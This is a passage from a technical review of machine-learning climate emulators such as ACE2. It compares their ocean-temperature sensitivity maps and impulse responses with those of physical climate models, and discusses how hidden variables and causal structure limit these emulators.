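Van Loon and colleagues made these maps with three versions of ACE. The map from ACE2 trained on the ERA5 reanalysis resembled the average of five physical models, with a negative response in the western Pacific and a positive one in the east, but its local responses were weaker. An older version trained on a weather-forecasting model gave a noisy map with the wrong sign in parts of the eastern Pacific, and extending its runs to 30 years did not help.

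They then used the maps to estimate how the planet's radiation had responded to the observed ocean warming since 1870. They multiplied each place's sensitivity by its temperature change and added up the results. The estimate should fall, because a warming planet should lose more energy to space, but it did not fall with the plausible-looking ACE2 map. The noisy map gave an estimate similar to those from the physical models, probably because errors cancelled.

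How plausible a map looks is therefore not a reliable guide to whether its total is right. The total also depends on the method. Maps based only on warm patches mostly produced a falling estimate and those based only on cool patches a rising one, for the physical models as well as for ACE. There is also no correct map for the real Earth to compare with. ERA5 does not use satellite measurements of the planet's radiation and misses the observed trend in that radiation, so even a perfect emulator of ERA5 would miss it too.

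Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, removed this uncertainty by training ACE2 on 51 years of output from EAMv3, the atmosphere of the US climate model E3SMv3. They ran the same 109 patches in both models and used EAMv3's results as the correct answer. The runs took 2.3 days on one graphics processor with ACE2, compared with the equivalent of 331 days on eight supercomputer nodes with EAMv3.

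For the three patches that Wu and colleagues examined in detail, the emulator's regional changes in radiation matched the physical model's well, with errors mostly below 5 watts per square metre and up to 10 in a few places. But large positive and negative changes cancel in the global average, leaving less than 0.5 watts per square metre. The sensitivity maps depend on that remainder, and the emulator's map had a correlation of 0.53 with the physical model's, so it accounts for only about 28% of the variation.

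Chance explains part of the gap between the two maps. Year-to-year variations alone give the difference a standard error of about 4 watts per square metre per degree, so Wu and colleagues counted only differences above 8. The differences in many low-latitude patches still exceeded this threshold. The largest disagreement was in the eastern tropical Pacific between the equator and 20°N, where warming raised the planet's net radiation in the emulator but not in EAMv3.

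Carbon dioxide cannot be the cause, because it was constant in the training data. Wu and colleagues suspect that 51 years contain too few distinct patterns of ocean temperature. If so, the problem resembles the one with carbon dioxide, because the network can learn little about the separate effects of parts of the ocean that warm and cool together. Training on the patch simulations would probably help, but it could take as much computation as getting the answer directly from EAMv3.

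The emulator reproduced the historical trend in radiation, but its reconstruction varied too little from year to year. Wu and colleagues do not yet recommend the emulator as a substitute for the physical model.

### Response theory

There are endless ways to disturb a climate model, and success in one experiment does not guarantee success in another. Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing a more basic quantity, the impulse response. It is the average effect of a tiny, momentary nudge to one variable on another variable some time later:

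Rₖⱼ(t) = (average xₖ at time t with the nudge − average xₖ at time t without it) / size of the nudge to xⱼ.

To calculate the response to a change in variable j, a researcher takes many starting states from a long simulation and runs the model twice from each, once unchanged and once with variable j shifted by about 1% of its usual variation. The response is the average difference between the paired runs.

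For one step of a deterministic emulator and a small enough perturbation, the average response is given by the signed average of the emulator's saliency maps over the same states. Over longer times the two calculations differ, because chaos amplifies the gradient of a single rollout but not the response of the average.

The impulse response matters because it predicts the effect of any small forcing. If f is a forcing that varies in time, the average change in xₖ is

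δ⟨xₖ(t)⟩ = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rₖⱼ(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ.

The formula treats a lasting change as a series of small impulses and adds up their delayed effects. An emulator with the correct impulse responses will therefore respond correctly to every small forcing, including untested ones. A 4 °C warming or a quadrupling of carbon dioxide may be too large for the formula, so experiments with changes of that size are still necessary.

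### When part of the system is hidden

Falasca tested how well a network can learn these responses with a system of three variables, whose equations share some features with those of the atmosphere:

dx₁ = (L₁₁x₁ + L₁₂x₂ + L₁₃x₃ + I x₁x₂) dt

dx₂ = (−L₁₂x₁ − I x₁² − γ₂x₂/ε) dt + (σ₂/√ε) dW₂

dx₃ = (−L₁₃x₁ − γ₃x₃/ε) dt + (σ₃/√ε) dW₃.

The dW terms are random noise, and a small ε makes x₂ and x₃ much faster than x₁. The equations also show why the time span of an importance map matters. Nudging x₂ has no immediate effect on x₃, because x₂ does not appear in the equation for x₃, but it changes x₁, which then changes x₃. A correct map would therefore show no link from x₂ to x₃ over a single step but would show one over a longer period.

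In the easier experiment, ε was 1 and the network was given all three variables for ten million time steps. It reproduced their usual behaviour and their impulse responses in both the average and the variance. A linear model came close on the average but could not produce any change in variance.

In the harder experiment, ε was 0.01 and the network received only x₁. The amount of data was the same, but the results depended heavily on how the model represented the two hidden variables.

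| Model of x₁ alone | Usual distribution | Response of the average | Response of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of constant strength | Inaccurate | Fades too slowly | Almost absent |
| Noise that depends on x₁ | Much better | Fades too slowly | Roughly right, fades too slowly |
| The same, trained on ten-step averages | Accurate | Not singled out | Close to correct |

The middle row is a warning for climate emulators, because that model looked good in an ordinary simulation but responded incorrectly to a nudge. Falasca concludes that emulators of the real climate have a basic limit, since observations never include every relevant variable.

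The success with random carbon dioxide suggests that this limit is not always severe. The ACE emulators have no cloud variables, yet the retrained one reproduced how changing clouds affect sunlight. Clouds adjust quickly to the surrounding air, so they may resemble the fast variables x₂ and x₃, which a model can represent indirectly if it has suitable data. Slow hidden variables, such as heat deep in the ocean, are probably harder to represent. Falasca's argument applies most strongly to emulators trained on observations, where nobody can run the missing experiments.

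Statistics offer a partial way around this. Under certain conditions, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem gives the impulse response of a system from its undisturbed behaviour. If the variables are roughly Gaussian, the matrix of responses is

R(t) ≈ C(t) C(0)⁻¹,

where C(t) contains the covariances between the variables now and the variables a time t earlier. An emulator trained on observations could then have at least an approximate standard to meet. But the formula requires the data to include the variables that matter. With only barometer readings and rainfall, it would predict that turning the needle brings rain.

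Falasca recommends building smaller models for particular questions. One such model used 20 patterns of ocean temperature and a single value for the planet's radiation, and was trained on 600 years of output from a physical climate model. Nudging each pattern from a million starting states gave a sensitivity map with the expected contrast between the western and eastern Pacific. In a simulation with carbon dioxide rising by 1% per year, the smaller model reproduced most of the trend in radiation caused by ocean warming (−0.034 watts per square metre per year, compared with −0.043 in the physical model). The smaller model's variance responses changed when Falasca retrained the noise component, so the paper omits them.

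In *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*, Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025) instead build the causal links into the emulator. The emulator condenses the map into a limited number of regional variables and learns which earlier variables affect which later ones. It accurately recovered the links in artificial data where they were known. However, the researchers specified how many variables and links to look for, which is not known in advance for the real climate, and the artificial system was linear.

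### Using maps to choose experiments

Despite these objections, importance maps are still useful, most of all for finding faults where physics determines the answer, or at least its sign. For example, if an emulator's surface radiation depends directly on carbon dioxide, something is wrong with the emulator, and researchers don't need a climate experiment to prove it. Saliency takes so little compute that a researcher can check every radiation output in minutes.

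When physics does not determine the answer, a map can help researchers decide which experiment to run. The nine random simulations covered 45 simulated years, which would take about four days to run one after another at the speed *ACE2-SOM* reports for SHiELD, 11.4 simulated years per day. A map with high scores for two inputs that always rise together is a good reason to run them. For the ocean, a researcher could use the emulator to compute the sensitivity to all 109 patches and then test only a few in the physical model, starting with those where the emulator's result is large or surprising.

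The regions chosen for testing should include some with importance scores near zero. An emulator can miss a real cause as easily as it can learn a false one, and testing only high-scoring regions would not reveal what it missed. The claim that teleconnections are negligible in the North Atlantic rests on near-zero scores, and warming a distant patch of ocean in CESM2 would test it directly.
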